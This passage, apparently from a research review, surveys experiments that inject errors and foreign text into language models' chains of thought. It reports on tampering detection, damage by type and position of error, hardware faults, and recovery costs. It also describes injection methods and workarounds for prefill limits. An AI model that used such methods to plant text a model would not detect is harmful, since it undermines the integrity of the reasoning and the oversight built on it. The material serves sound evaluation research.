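To use resampling in an injection test, the tester needs errors the model makes by itself, which are rare on problems it can solve. If the model gets a step wrong 1% of the time, finding one error takes about 100 samples on average, and at 0.01% it takes about 10,000.

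A tester can more easily get fluent, misleading reasoning in the model's own words by adapting another experiment by Macar and colleagues. They gave a small reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint in favour of a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion, and selected 40 chains that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved openings of various lengths from each chain to a prompt without the hint and had the model continue. The model gave the wrong answer more often as the opening got longer, usually without a jump at any one sentence. This method is less useful for studying a single false step, because the bias is spread over many sentences.

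Resampled errors are better for testing how a model handles its own mistakes. Off-policy edits are realistic when the test simulates a bad tool result or an attacker's text, since the model would not have written those either.

### Whether models notice the change

A model that notices tampering may become more careful, or may infer that someone is testing it. Its recovery rate would then be a poor estimate of how often it recovers from natural errors. An explicit correction is not enough to show that the model noticed tampering. If the injected error is "42 + 14 = 54", a model that writes "Wait, 42 + 14 is 56" may be treating the 54 as its own mistake.

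In an informal 2025 study, *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering*, Cywiński and colleagues edited the chains of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on mathematics problems. The models rarely flagged the edits, though they were more likely to detect ones that contradicted instructions or affected decisions. In *Prefill awareness*, Africa, Souly and colleagues found that detection of altered message histories varied between models and datasets, and that models rarely mentioned the changes unprompted.

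*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models: gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a large Qwen3 model. It used six kinds of edit: inserting an irrelevant step, deleting one step, deleting the second half of the chain, paraphrasing one step, paraphrasing the whole chain, and replacing the chain with another model's. To measure detection, it altered half of the chains, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

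Without a warning, the models did no better than chance at spotting changes to their chains. When the prompt warned them that their reasoning might have been altered, they did only modestly better, and the difference was often not statistically significant. On two of the three question sets, most models could not reliably tell that half of the chain was missing. They were also about as good at spotting changes in other models' chains as in their own, which suggests that they were looking for odd reasoning in general and did not recognise their own writing.

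The researchers then told the models how one step had been changed and asked them to identify it. On one set of questions, the models found an inserted irrelevant step 42.5–89.5% of the time, but a deleted or paraphrased step less than 10% of the time. Models can therefore often spot an irrelevant injected step when they are looking for it. None of the six edits was designed to introduce a false calculation or claim, so the results do not show how often models suspect tampering when they come across a wrong step.

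Wang and colleagues reported stronger detection in Claude Opus 4.5, whose balanced accuracy for altered thinking was 67.6%. This is the average of two rates: Claude identified roughly 35% of altered texts and accepted 100% of unaltered texts as its own. The result is a low estimate because Claude was asked for a one-word verdict with no reasoning beforehand. With the most effective prompting they tried, it identified 95% of the altered thinking.

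They also measured resistance, meaning that the model went back to its usual preference and did not follow the inserted text. For altered thinking, their figures for Claude work out roughly as follows:

| | Returned to its usual preference | Followed the inserted text |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the text as foreign | 24% | 11% |
| Took the text for its own | 25% | 40% |

Claude both detected and resisted the injection in 24% of cases, compared with about 17% if the two were unrelated, which indicates a moderate link. Across all the models and methods, detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether a model flagged the text, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether the model followed it. A tester who only counts reports of tampering will therefore miss many cases in which the model returns, without comment, to what it would have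 said without the injection.

### Why the two studies differ, and what outsiders cannot test

The results are closer than they first appear, since 67.6% is also only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. The main difference is that Claude raised no false alarms, so whenever it called a text foreign, it was right.

The content of the edits probably explains some of the remaining difference. Wang and colleagues chose questions that each model had answered the same way across seven rewordings, then inserted an argument for the opposite choice. A model can compare that argument with its own stable preference, but a paraphrased or deleted step in a science problem gives it no similar clue. The models also differed, and only four of the eight that Wang and colleagues tested clearly beat chance. No one has run both sets of edits on the same models, so the contribution of each factor is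 unknown.

Formatting can also reveal an edit. Wang and colleagues found that their testing software had added hidden tags to some messages, which Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned as a clue. Removing the tags changed detection rates substantially. Testers should inspect the exact text that reaches the model. They can also ask the model whether anyone altered its reasoning, but only after it has finished its answer, because the question itself could prompt it to look for edits. Comparing recovery in the cases it flags with recovery in the rest gives a rough idea of how much detection affects recovery.

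Napa and colleagues point out that the models most likely to notice changes are probably the leading closed ones, whose developers do not let outsiders prefill the chain of thought. Wang and colleagues worked around this by switching off the real reasoning and opening a thinking block in the visible answer. The 67.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 was therefore measured on text that looks like reasoning but is part of the reply. Only Anthropic can directly test whether Claude would detect changes to its actual reasoning equally well.

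Newer Claude models reject requests that prefill the last assistant turn, so even this workaround is disappearing. Outsiders can still put a false value into a tool result or a document, or present altered reasoning in a new turn. These tests show how a closed model handles bad input, but not whether it would repair the same error in the middle of its own reasoning.

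## Which errors do the most damage, and where in the chain

A model that corrects a wrong sum may still give a wrong answer when the chain switches from minutes to seconds halfway through. Aravindan and Kejriwal compared the effects of five kinds of corruption on 13 models, using grade-school word problems. They had each model finish partly worked solutions, once from intact steps and once from corrupted ones, and measured how much its accuracy fell.

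### Five kinds of corruption

The table shows average losses in percentage points, with gains as negative numbers, for four small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and for eight stronger ones, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2. GPT-4o mini has its own column because it did much worse than the stronger models on arithmetic and units.

| Corruption | Example | Small models | GPT-4o mini | Stronger models |
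|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | 9 × 4 = 15 | 45 | 25 | 4 |
| Changed unit | 8 × 30 minutes = 14,400 seconds | 14 | 20 | 4 |
| False claim beside the right sum | "The problem author thinks 14 − 12 = 4" | 8 | −2 | 1 |
| Skipped steps | The chain jumps to "Therefore, the answer is:" | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Redundant steps | Ice hockey records added to a sum about goals | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Wrong arithmetic did by far the most damage in small models. Ministral 3B lost 58 points, Gemma 3 4B lost 56, Llama 3.1 8B lost 35 and Ministral 8B lost 29. GPT-5.2 lost 7, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost none. Aravindan and Kejriwal mark none of the stronger models' losses as statistically significant, so the ranking of those small losses is uncertain.

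The paper's discussion does not always match its tables. It gives GPT-4o mini a 7-point loss from wrong arithmetic, but that figure is GPT-5.2's. It also puts the loss from changed units at 20–30% even for the largest models, but in the tables the stronger models lose only 1 to 8 points.

Aravindan and Kejriwal also fitted trend lines to the results. With each tenfold increase in parameters, the loss from wrong arithmetic fell by 17 points, the loss from changed units by 4, and the losses from false claims and skipped steps by 3 each. These slopes are rough because several companies do not publish the size of their models, so the fit uses assumed sizes, such as a trillion parameters for GPT-4o mini.

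### Why units are hard and redundant steps are easy

A model that redoes the sum in the step 42 + 14 = 54 will find the error. Redoing the calculation doesn't help with the step "10 × 16 minutes = 9,600 seconds", which is true but in the wrong unit, because the question asks for minutes. To notice that, a model has to look back at the question. Given this step in a problem about washing windows, GPT-4o mini worked out the correct 160 minutes, then converted it to seconds and answered 9,600. On a similar problem, Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out the wrong unit and went back to minutes.

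Better arithmetic therefore protects a model less against a changed unit than against a wrong sum. This may explain why the average loss from wrong arithmetic was about eleven times smaller in the stronger models, while the loss from changed units was only about three times smaller. Scoring may explain part of the remaining loss from changed units. As Aravindan and Kejriwal point out, many of the questions ask only "how long" something takes, so an answer in seconds can be right and still be marked wrong. The evidence that changed units remain a problem for models of every size is therefore weak.

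Redundant steps leave every number in the solution correct, so the model only needs to ignore the extra text. The test was also easy. In the hockey problem, the chain already contained the final calculation and its result, 92, though Ministral 8B still answered 46, apparently because it halved the result again. Ministral 3B solved 99% of the problems from the intact chains in this test, compared with 78–86% in the other four tests, which suggests that these chains left less work to do. Irrelevant text early in a hard problem could do more harm.

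A false claim does less damage than a wrong sum because the correct sum is still there for the model to use, but it can cause errors indirectly. In one problem, someone does 30 squats and adds 5 each day. The chain correctly reached 45, followed by the injected claim that the author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B did not use the 4, but it treated the daily increase as itself growing by 5 and answered 60. Checking the continuation only for the injected number would miss this kind of error.

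On questions that need little arithmetic, the wording of the error matters. Jia and Mu found that confidently asserting a wrong option propagated 31% of the time on general knowledge questions, while contradicting a premise propagated 8.5% of the time. On harder reasoning puzzles, the figures were 44% and 32%. But on school mathematics, contradicting a premise was among the most damaging ways to inject an error, so the ranking depends on the task.

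### Early and late errors

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, found that later errors did more harm than early ones in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model without reasoning training. This contradicts the common assumption that early errors do the most harm because more of the chain builds on them. They took correct solutions to grade-school problems, altered one number or swapped one operator, and had the model continue from there. In four-step solutions, altering a number lowered accuracy by 15 points at step 2, 30 at step 3 and 52 at step 4. They call this late-stage fragility and suggest that the model becomes less likely to depart from its line of reasoning as it goes on.

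A simpler explanation is that a late error leaves the model fewer steps to correct it. Swapping an operator in step 2 caused a 44-point drop when the solution had only two steps, but an 18-point drop when a third step followed. The two-step problems were slightly easier for the model, so difficulty does not explain their larger drop.

The results for altered numbers fit a constant repair rate. The share of wrong answers was 56% with no steps left, 34% with one and 19% with two, so it fell by about 40% with each extra step. This corresponds to a repair rate of about 0.4 in the two-state model of errors and repairs. But three data points are weak evidence, and an appendix to the same paper gives conflicting figures. There, altered numbers lowered accuracy by almost the same amount at steps 2, 3 and 4 (60, 60 and 62 points), and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

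Other experiments found that early errors do more damage. Von Recum and colleagues found this in reasoning models, and Jia and Mu found it in Gemma-2-9B-IT, where 33.5% of errors propagated when they came a quarter of the way through the chain, 27.4% at the halfway point and 22.5% at three-quarters. Gemma-2-9B-IT is not a reasoning model either, so the type of model cannot fully explain why the experiments disagree.

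The results differ partly because the studies placed errors at different points in the chain. Zhang, Wu and colleagues measured the largest losses from errors in the very last step, while Jia and Mu's latest errors usually left the model some of the chain to write. When Jia and Mu compared only chains with three or four steps left, the steady trend disappeared: 29.4% of early errors propagated, 23.1% of middle ones and 30.6% of late ones. Hard puzzles were overrepresented in the late group, and task difficulty had a stronger effect than position.

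"Late" also means something different in the long chains of reasoning models. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two small reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, on competition mathematics. They counted everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step, which could contain a whole attempt at the problem. Even when this step was enough to give the right answer, the models then wrote about as much as they did after a wrong first step. An error near the end of such a chain may therefore come after the model has found the answer. In a four-step solution, the answer usually first appears in the last step, and an error there replaces it.

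A poor start seems to matter in long chains. When the first step led to a wrong answer, the final answer's accuracy was 40 points lower on average. The gap was 43 points on the hardest questions and 33 on the easiest, so question difficulty does not fully explain it. These errors occurred naturally, though, and a chain that starts badly may have other weaknesses that an injected error would not reproduce.

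Early errors take more work to repair when later steps depend on them, but the model also has more chances to notice them. If the 42 in the buttons problem is wrong, the model has to redo two later calculations, whereas a wrong 28 at the end affects no later steps. To separate these effects, a tester would need to independently vary the number of steps left and the number of later steps that use the error, in the same model.

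For short solutions, the evidence favours checking the last steps most carefully. Zhang, Wu and colleagues built a correction method, ASCoT, that does this. With Llama-3.1-8B, it solved 86.9% of grade-school problems, compared with 84.3% when it treated all positions alike. In a long chain, checking the initial approach may make more sense.

### A wrong result after correct steps

Liao and colleagues also injected errors. They took a correct final summary of a solution, removed the sentences that directly gave the answer, and placed the rest at the start of a new chain. In one version they changed the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or 10. They then added "Alternatively" and let the model continue. The change reduced the R1-trained model's accuracy from 94.8% to 28.5%, and Qwen3-8B's from 71.4% to 37.0%.

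This experiment is evidence that a model may accept a stated result even when the working before it points to a different one. It is weaker evidence for Liao and colleagues' conclusion that first steps matter most, because the altered number was the result of a complete solution and they did not test the same text later in the chain. On their benchmark of faulty first steps, eight open reasoning models lost at most 11.4%.

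A reasoning model can adopt a wrong result from earlier in its chain of thought even when it redoes the steps correctly. Cui, Hooi and colleagues call this "compromising thought" in *Process or Result?*, which tested DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao. They took correct reasoning by R1, changed digits in the results of its calculations, and showed it to each model as the model's own earlier thinking. In one test, R1 had to multiply 38,697,082 by 4,133,991. It redid the multiplication and got every running total right until the last addition, where it wrote 159,973,389,714,262, the altered result from the prompt, instead of 159,973,388,714,262.

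On word problems with one changed digit, R1, Kimi and Doubao adopted the altered result every time they gave an answer. o1 did so about a third of the time, and o3-mini never did. R1 spent 14–18 seconds on problems that had originally taken it 74–150 seconds, which suggests it checked the result only briefly. o3-mini took longer than it had the first time. On some problems R1 returned no answer, and Cui and colleagues could trigger this just by giving R1 its own earlier reasoning.

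Warning the models about the error did not reliably help. Kimi and Doubao kept adopting the altered result even when instructed in the prompt to ignore the earlier thinking because it was wrong. Prefilling R1's reply with a similar statement fixed this on word problems but made it worse on multiplication.

The models noticed larger changes more often, but Jia and Mu found that the size of an error made almost no difference in Gemma. On school mathematics, errors propagated 6.1% of the time when the error added 1 to a number and 5.9% when it doubled the number. Models can redo a small sum exactly, while they may check a 15-digit product with a rough estimate, which can reveal a large change but not one wrong digit in the middle.

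Cui and colleagues used only six word problems and a small set of long additions and multiplications, and all five models they tested date from early 2025 or before. The result for Qwen3-8B suggests that the weakness persisted in at least one newer small model. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) cites Garcia (2026), who shows that models, especially small ones, tend to follow the final answer stated in a chain they read.

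Stronger models resist at least crude arithmetic errors. Aravindan and Kejriwal put a false result after a correctly written calculation, and neither GPT-5.2 nor Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost any accuracy. But some of the false results were absurd, such as 3/4 × 4000 = −8528. None of these experiments tested the leading models of late 2026 on a subtle change to a long calculation.

### Faults in the hardware

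Errors can also start in the chips that run the model. A high-energy particle or ageing silicon can flip a bit, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse, without any warning. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one bit per run in three models with about 4 to 9 billion parameters, on 13 sets of tasks. Some flips changed an intermediate result in the calculation, and others changed a weight, one of the numbers the model learned in training. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by at most about 5 points on any set of tasks.

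Most of these faults disappear because little information passes from one token to the next. The software in these experiments always picked the highest-scoring token, so a flipped bit that changes the scores but not the top token leaves the text unchanged, and the next calculation starts from the correct token. The network's layers also weaken many faults before they reach the scores. Faults in the last three or four layers did more damage because few layers remained to weaken them, just as an error in the last step of a short chain leaves little room for repair.

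If the fault does change the token, for example so that the model writes 54 buttons instead of 56, it becomes an ordinary error in the text. The model then has to correct it, even if the hardware works correctly from then on.

A fault can also affect later tokens without changing the current one. Models store intermediate results for earlier text in the KV cache, and later tokens are computed using any entries the fault has corrupted. Flipping bits in this cache lowered scores on school science questions by only 0.2–0.8 points. A flipped bit in a weight is more persistent because the model uses the wrong weight for every later token. On a set of programming tasks, average accuracy fell from 42.4% without faults to 40.2% when a fault hit an intermediate result while the model was reading the prompt, and to 38.2% when a fault hit a weight. If a system chooses tokens partly at random, a small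 change in the scores can also lead to a different token even when the top-scoring one stays the same.

The damage also depends on which bit flips. In the 16-bit number format that Huang and colleagues mainly used, flipping the highest bit of the exponent can multiply a number by 65,536. Flips at that position reduced one model's accuracy on yes/no questions to 63%, while flips at every other position left it at 80% or higher.

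The models recovered less often from faults at early tokens than from faults at later ones. But when Huang and colleagues examined one mathematics problem in detail, faults at most positions had almost no effect, while faults at two positions lowered accuracy by up to 10%. They think such critical tokens are probably ones the reasoning depends on, such as numbers in a calculation, and not words like "the". If so, a fault's position matters less than how much later steps rely on the token.

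Two of the tested protections add fairly little overhead. One generates the first token twice and starts again if the two versions differ. This caught 82% of harmful faults that occurred while the model was reading the prompt and generating the first token, and it added 3.4% to the wait for that token. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the cache, so both versions relied on the same bad data. The other protection calculates a checksum for a matrix multiplication in two ways, so that a mismatch reveals a fault. Protecting about 31% of the multiplication work prevented 80–90% of the accuracy loss.

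### Damage and protection by kind of error

Researchers have measured the protection that stronger models, stricter checks on late steps, and the two hardware checks provide. The other protections in the table are inferred from how each error does its damage. All losses are in percentage points.

| Error | Typical damage | What protects against it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | 29–58 in small models, 0–8 in stronger ones | A stronger model, or a calculator that redoes each sum |
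| Changed unit | 6–33 in small models, 1–8 in stronger ones | Naming the unit in the question and checking it in the answer |
| False claim beside a correct step | 2–17 in small models, 0–4 in stronger ones | A stronger model |
| Skipped steps | 0–15 in small models, 0–1 in stronger ones | A stronger model, or room to write out the missing steps |
| Redundant steps | 0–6 in all models | Usually nothing needed |
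| Error in the last step of a short chain | 44–57 in Qwen2.5-7B | Stricter checks on late steps |
| Wrong result after correct steps | 34–66 in two small reasoning models | Solving the problem again without seeing the old result |
| Single flipped bit in hardware | Up to about 5 on average | Generating the first token twice, and checksums |

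## How reasoning models recover, and what recovery costs

Reasoning models usually get past a wrong step on problems they can already solve. The broadest evidence comes from von Recum and colleagues, who had nine open models continue from damaged versions of their own chains. They used 231 science problems and 326 logic puzzles in addition to the 600 olympiad problems, and every model had already solved all of them. As the models recovered, they often expressed doubt with words such as "Wait". The study also measured how much longer the chains became.

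### Seven ways to disrupt a chain

Three of the seven edits were meant to mislead the model: a plausible wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, and a sentence that begins a line of reasoning about an unrelated topic, such as bias in machine learning. Two added noise: a paragraph from Wikipedia and random characters scattered through a step. The last two were harmless: a correct step written by another model and a paraphrase of the whole chain so far.

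The table gives average scores, in percent, on the mathematics problems when the edit came a tenth of the way through the chain. Each score appears to be the share of individual continuations that reached the right answer. The R1-Distill models learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. LG made EXAONE-Deep-32B, and Alibaba made QwQ-32B.

| Edit | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | EXAONE-Deep-32B | QwQ-32B |
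|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | 85.1 | 99.0 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
| Wrong step | 81.6 | 98.8 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| Invented fact | 82.9 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 99.6 |
| Random characters | 80.2 | 98.8 | 99.6 | 98.5 |
| Wikipedia paragraph | 73.0 | 98.0 | 93.2 | 84.7 |
| Unrelated opening | 82.5 | 91.8 | 48.7 | 96.6 |
| Paraphrase | 79.1 | 81.3 | 99.5 | 99.1 |

A wrong step did only slightly more harm than a correct step by the same writer. The difference was 3.5 points in the 1.5B model and less than 2 points in each of the other eight models. The true difference may be somewhat larger, because at least one of the steps labelled wrong was correct.

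Off-topic text did more damage in some models. EXAONE-Deep-32B reached the right answer less than half the time when a single unrelated sentence appeared early in the chain, but 80% of the time when the sentence appeared near the end. QwQ-32B had more trouble with the Wikipedia paragraph. Its score fell to 76.5% when the paragraph came late, an exception to the general finding that early disruptions do more harm.

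Scores on the science problems were lower, ranging from 78% to 98% across models even after an early correct step. Some models probably solved these problems less reliably to begin with, so a low score on them is weak evidence that a model failed to recover.

In a harder test on the logic puzzles, the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B still got 99.1% of the puzzles right after five wrong steps. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B fell from 98.9% after one wrong step to 94.7% after five, and the 1.5B model fell from 63.4% to 45.6%.

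If each wrong step carried the same independent risk of failure, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B would have scored 0.989^5, or 94.6%, after five wrong steps. Its actual score was almost exactly that, so a failure rate of about 1% per wrong step added up to about 5%. The same calculation for the 1.5B model gives 10%, far below its actual score. That model probably failed certain puzzles whether it was given one wrong step or five, and solved others in both cases.

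### Doubt after a disruption

In one example, the inserted Wikipedia paragraph was about slavery and the US Constitution. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and went back to it. After an inserted invented fact, it wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the wording of the problem. It also wrote "Wait" after a correct step from another model, but then checked the step and accepted it.

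To measure how common such reactions were, von Recum and colleagues had a language model label the 20 sentences after each edit. A sentence counted as doubtful if it indicated that the earlier reasoning contained an error or something irrelevant. In unedited chains, 15.3% of sentences were doubtful. The share rose sharply after an edit, especially after noise or misleading text, and returned to normal within about five sentences. It was slightly higher in chains that eventually reached the right answer.

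In a check on 400 sentences, the labelling model caught nearly every doubtful sentence but also flagged 12% of the ordinary ones. At that rate, most of the 15.3% of sentences flagged in undisturbed chains would be false alarms. Two of the ten largest groups of flagged sentences were plain mathematics, such as a statement about greatest common divisors. The rise after an edit is stronger evidence than the baseline, because false alarms should affect both edited and undisturbed chains.

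### Does doubt cause the recovery?

The researchers call doubt a central recovery mechanism, mainly because accuracy fell after paraphrasing removed much of it. A judge model rated 92–98% of the paraphrases, depending on the subject, as equivalent in content to the original. But only 6.8% of the sentences in the paraphrased text expressed doubt, as did only 7.6% of the sentences the models wrote next. In three of the R1-Distill models, the chains became about 60% shorter and accuracy fell. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved 81% of the mathematics problems after an early paraphrase, compared with 99% after an added correct step.

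Besides changing the amount of doubt, however, a paraphrase can make rough work read like a finished solution, which the model may then continue in the same brief style. QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B still solved over 99% of the problems after an early paraphrase, although paraphrasing shortened their chains by an average of 44% and 22%, respectively. Much of the text that paraphrasing removed was evidently unnecessary for these models.

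A more direct test is to add doubt and see whether recovery improves. On the logic puzzles, the researchers inserted "Wait" right after each edit and measured the rise in the share of chains where most continuations were right. After an unrelated opening, the share rose by 20.5 points early in the chain and 6.7 points near the end. After a wrong step or an invented fact, it rose by about 1 point or less, partly because most models already recovered from these. After a paraphrase, it rose by at most 3 points, which weakly supports the idea that missing doubt caused the loss, though one "Wait" may not restore a hesitant style for the rest of the chain. The researchers report no comparison with a neutral word such as "Now", so some of the gain could come from any interruption.

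They also swapped models partway through. One model wrote the first 30% of the chain, and after the edit another model continued it:

| Model that continued | Opening by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Opening by R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Opening by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.3% | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.8% | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 97.1% | 98.4% | 99.3% |

Changing the model that continued the reasoning made a difference of about 30 points, compared with 2 to 3 points for changing the model that wrote the opening. A weak model therefore gained little from an opening in a strong model's style. The stronger model is also better at mathematics and logic, so the swap does not show how much of the difference comes from doubt.

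The cleanest causal evidence comes from models not trained to reason. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) tested four such models, which stated their confidence after each step. At their first mistake, they still reported an average confidence of 95–99.9%. Theron then changed the stated confidence at that step to 10% or 95%, so that the two versions differed only in that number. The low figure raised the rate of correction by 3.7 to 22.5 points. But after a correct step, low confidence made the models abandon sound reasoning, and solve rates fell by up to 22.8 points.

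Doubt can therefore cause a correction, but it helps only if it comes at the right place. A general prompt to be doubtful has much less effect. *DoubtBench* (Ahuja, Dwivedi and Kurmi, 2026) added self-doubt to prompts that already told the model to check its work. Accuracy changed by −1.4 to +2.6 points across six models, and fell in three of them.

Much of the doubt expressed in ordinary chains also corrects little. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight reasoning models on mathematics and found that what they wrote after their first candidate answer mostly confirmed it. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes "waits" that come before the probability of the right answer jumps, when the model is still revising its approach, from those that come after, when it is rechecking. A count of "waits" combines the two. Actual self-correction is more strongly linked to success. *Amplified Does Not Mean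 Predictive* (2026) found that, among chains with at least one detected failure, the recovery rate was 39 percentage points higher for those with self-correction. Easier problems could account for part of this correlation.

### The cost in extra text

A right answer can hide a good deal of extra work. Von Recum and colleagues compared the length of each disrupted chain with the original, leaving out the inserted text. The table gives the average change in percent:

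| Edit | Median of nine models | QwQ-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Phi-4-reasoning-plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | +6 | +8 | +14 | +404 |
| Wrong step | +16 | +16 | +32 | +390 |
| Invented fact | +20 | +18 | +66 | +392 |
| Random characters | +18 | +6 | +111 | +502 |
| Wikipedia paragraph | +158 | +167 | +665 | +625 |
| Unrelated opening | +35 | +35 | +146 | +441 |
| Paraphrase | −37 | −44 | −37 | +331 |

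Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft model, wrote about five times as much even after a correct step, so its extra text is mostly a reaction to being restarted from an edited chain and is little evidence of how it responds to errors. The model also skews the averages, since a wrong step lengthened chains by 58% on average across the nine models, but by no more than 32% in any of the other eight.

For most models, irrelevant text lengthened the reasoning far more than a mistake did. A wrong step is short, and the model can reject it by redoing one calculation, whereas a paragraph on another subject gives it more to discuss before it returns to the problem.

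The percentages can be turned into tokens with a typical chain length. On one set of coding tasks, *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) puts QwQ-32B's reasoning at 2,492 tokens. If the same percentages held there:

- a wrong step would add 2,492 × 0.164 ≈ 409 tokens, for a total of about 2,900;
- a Wikipedia paragraph would add 2,492 × 1.672 ≈ 4,167 tokens, for a total of about 6,660.

A developer who capped the reasoning at twice its usual length, or 4,984 tokens, would leave enough room for a chain with the wrong step but cut off a typical chain disrupted by the paragraph. If one chain in 20 contained such a paragraph, the average length of all chains would rise by about 208 tokens, or 8%. An agent that reads many web pages could need the extra tokens much more often.

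### Finding a mistake in a finished chain

To correct an error explicitly, a model has to find it, and earlier models were poor at this. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a test built from 2,186 chains of thought by Google's PaLM 2. The chains cover five tasks, including sorting words alphabetically and keeping track of objects as people swap them. In one chain, the model is sorting four words and leaves out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. For four of the tasks, at least three people marked the first mistake in each chain, and they almost always agreed. For the fifth, which involves closing brackets in the right order, the marking was mostly automatic.

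Tyen and colleagues asked models to name the first wrong step in a chain of thought or say that there was none. GPT-4 answered correctly for 39.8% of the chains. Fixing a mistake was easier. When they told PaLM 2 where its mistake was and had it rewrite the chain from there, it corrected 18–44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task. When it restarted from a random step instead, it corrected only 5–22%.

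Von Recum and colleagues reran the test on newer models. These are the percentages of chains for which each model gave the right location:

| Task | GPT-4 | Qwen3-30B Instruct | Qwen3-30B Thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0 | 76.0 | 76.4 | 91.0 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 92.0 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 57.2 | 76.8 | 82.7 |
| Closing brackets | 17.1 | 15.2 | 38.1 | 88.7 |
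| Sorting words | 35.0 | 2.8 | 50.8 | 64.3 |

Averaged over the five tasks, o3 scored 84%, more than twice GPT-4's score. Part of the gap arose because GPT-4 had to answer immediately after seeing the whole chain. Its average rose to 52.9% when it judged one step at a time. When it could also reason about each step, it scored 90.7% on the shuffled objects, close to o3's 92.0%, but its score on logical deduction fell to 10.3%.

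The two Qwen3 models are a closer comparison, because only one is a reasoning model. They did equally well on arithmetic and shuffled objects, but the reasoning model did far better on the other three tasks. Training to reason therefore explains only part of the progress since GPT-4.

### When foreign text opens the reasoning

A model that can find a mistake when asked may still miss one while it is working. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee et al., 2025) tested both abilities with the same texts. It used 2,064 questions in mathematics, science and programming, and four kinds of unhelpful text: rambling with no content, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question, and a wrong solution by a 1.5B model.

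The researchers first asked R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters whether each text was helpful. The larger models recognised the unrelated reasoning almost perfectly, but all the models were poor at recognising wrong solutions. They then placed the same texts at the start of the models' own reasoning and let the models continue. Accuracy fell for every kind of text, by as much as 92% of its original level.

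Smaller models sometimes recovered better than larger ones. When the injected text was the first tenth of an unrelated chain, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Two other model families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep, showed a similar trend.

The researchers read 30 successes and 30 failures of the 70B model on these short unrelated openings. In 16 of the successes, the model detected during its reasoning that it was working on the wrong question. In nine it returned to the right question only in the visible answer, and in five it was right by chance. In 28 of the failures, the model carried on with the unrelated reasoning. It showed doubt at least once in 29 of the 30 failures by rechecking a detail of the wrong problem. Doubt therefore does not lead to recovery unless the model also looks back at the question.

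Prompting for doubt only partly restored accuracy. An instruction to look for mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 points. Appending "But wait, let me think again" to the inserted text raised accuracy by 15–34 points when the text was a wrong solution or a complete chain about an altered question, but accuracy still reached at most about half its normal level.

### Why the two sets of results differ

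In the tests by von Recum and colleagues, the model had already written at least the first tenth of its own chain, which usually includes a restatement of the problem, whereas the models that Yang, Lee and colleagues tested had written nothing. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, provide the best evidence that this difference matters. They interrupted each of 15 open models with part of its own reasoning about a different question, at five points from the very start to 80% of the way through. Recovery was clearly worst at the very start. When they kept the model's own first paragraph, which mostly repeats the question and adds no new information, average recovery rose above 83.5% in 13 of the 15 models.

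Measured recovery also depends on the choice of problems. Li and Goyal report average recovery of 74.9% on mathematics problems that all 15 models had solved eight times out of eight, but about 54% when each model was tested on problems it had solved by itself, whether or not the others could. Using only easy, reliably solved problems therefore made the models look about 21 percentage points more robust. Von Recum and colleagues also used only problems that every model had solved, while Yang, Lee and colleagues kept the full question sets for most kinds of text.

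The two sets of tests also inserted different amounts of text. The unrelated opening in the first was one sentence, whereas even the short version in the second was a tenth of a full chain. A complete chain also ends with an answer, so the model has little left to do except copy it.

These differences explain much of the disagreement, but some models are fragile under either design. EXAONE-Deep-32B had trouble with a single unrelated sentence even when it had written part of the chain itself. In Li and Goyal's experiments, AM-Thinking-32B scored highest on the mathematics benchmarks but recovered only 33.4% of the time on the shared problems, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time. Small models trained on AM-Thinking-32B's correct solutions recovered less often than those trained on other teachers' solutions, and reinforcement learning removed the difference. How a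 model is trained therefore seems to matter more than its size. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that agents that performed better on scientific tasks sometimes lost more accuracy after a disruption.

A high benchmark score thus does not guarantee that a model will recover from irrelevant text. Someone choosing a model needs to test it with irrelevant text of the kind and length it will encounter in use, including text that appears before the model has restated its task.

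### When the wrong start is the model's own

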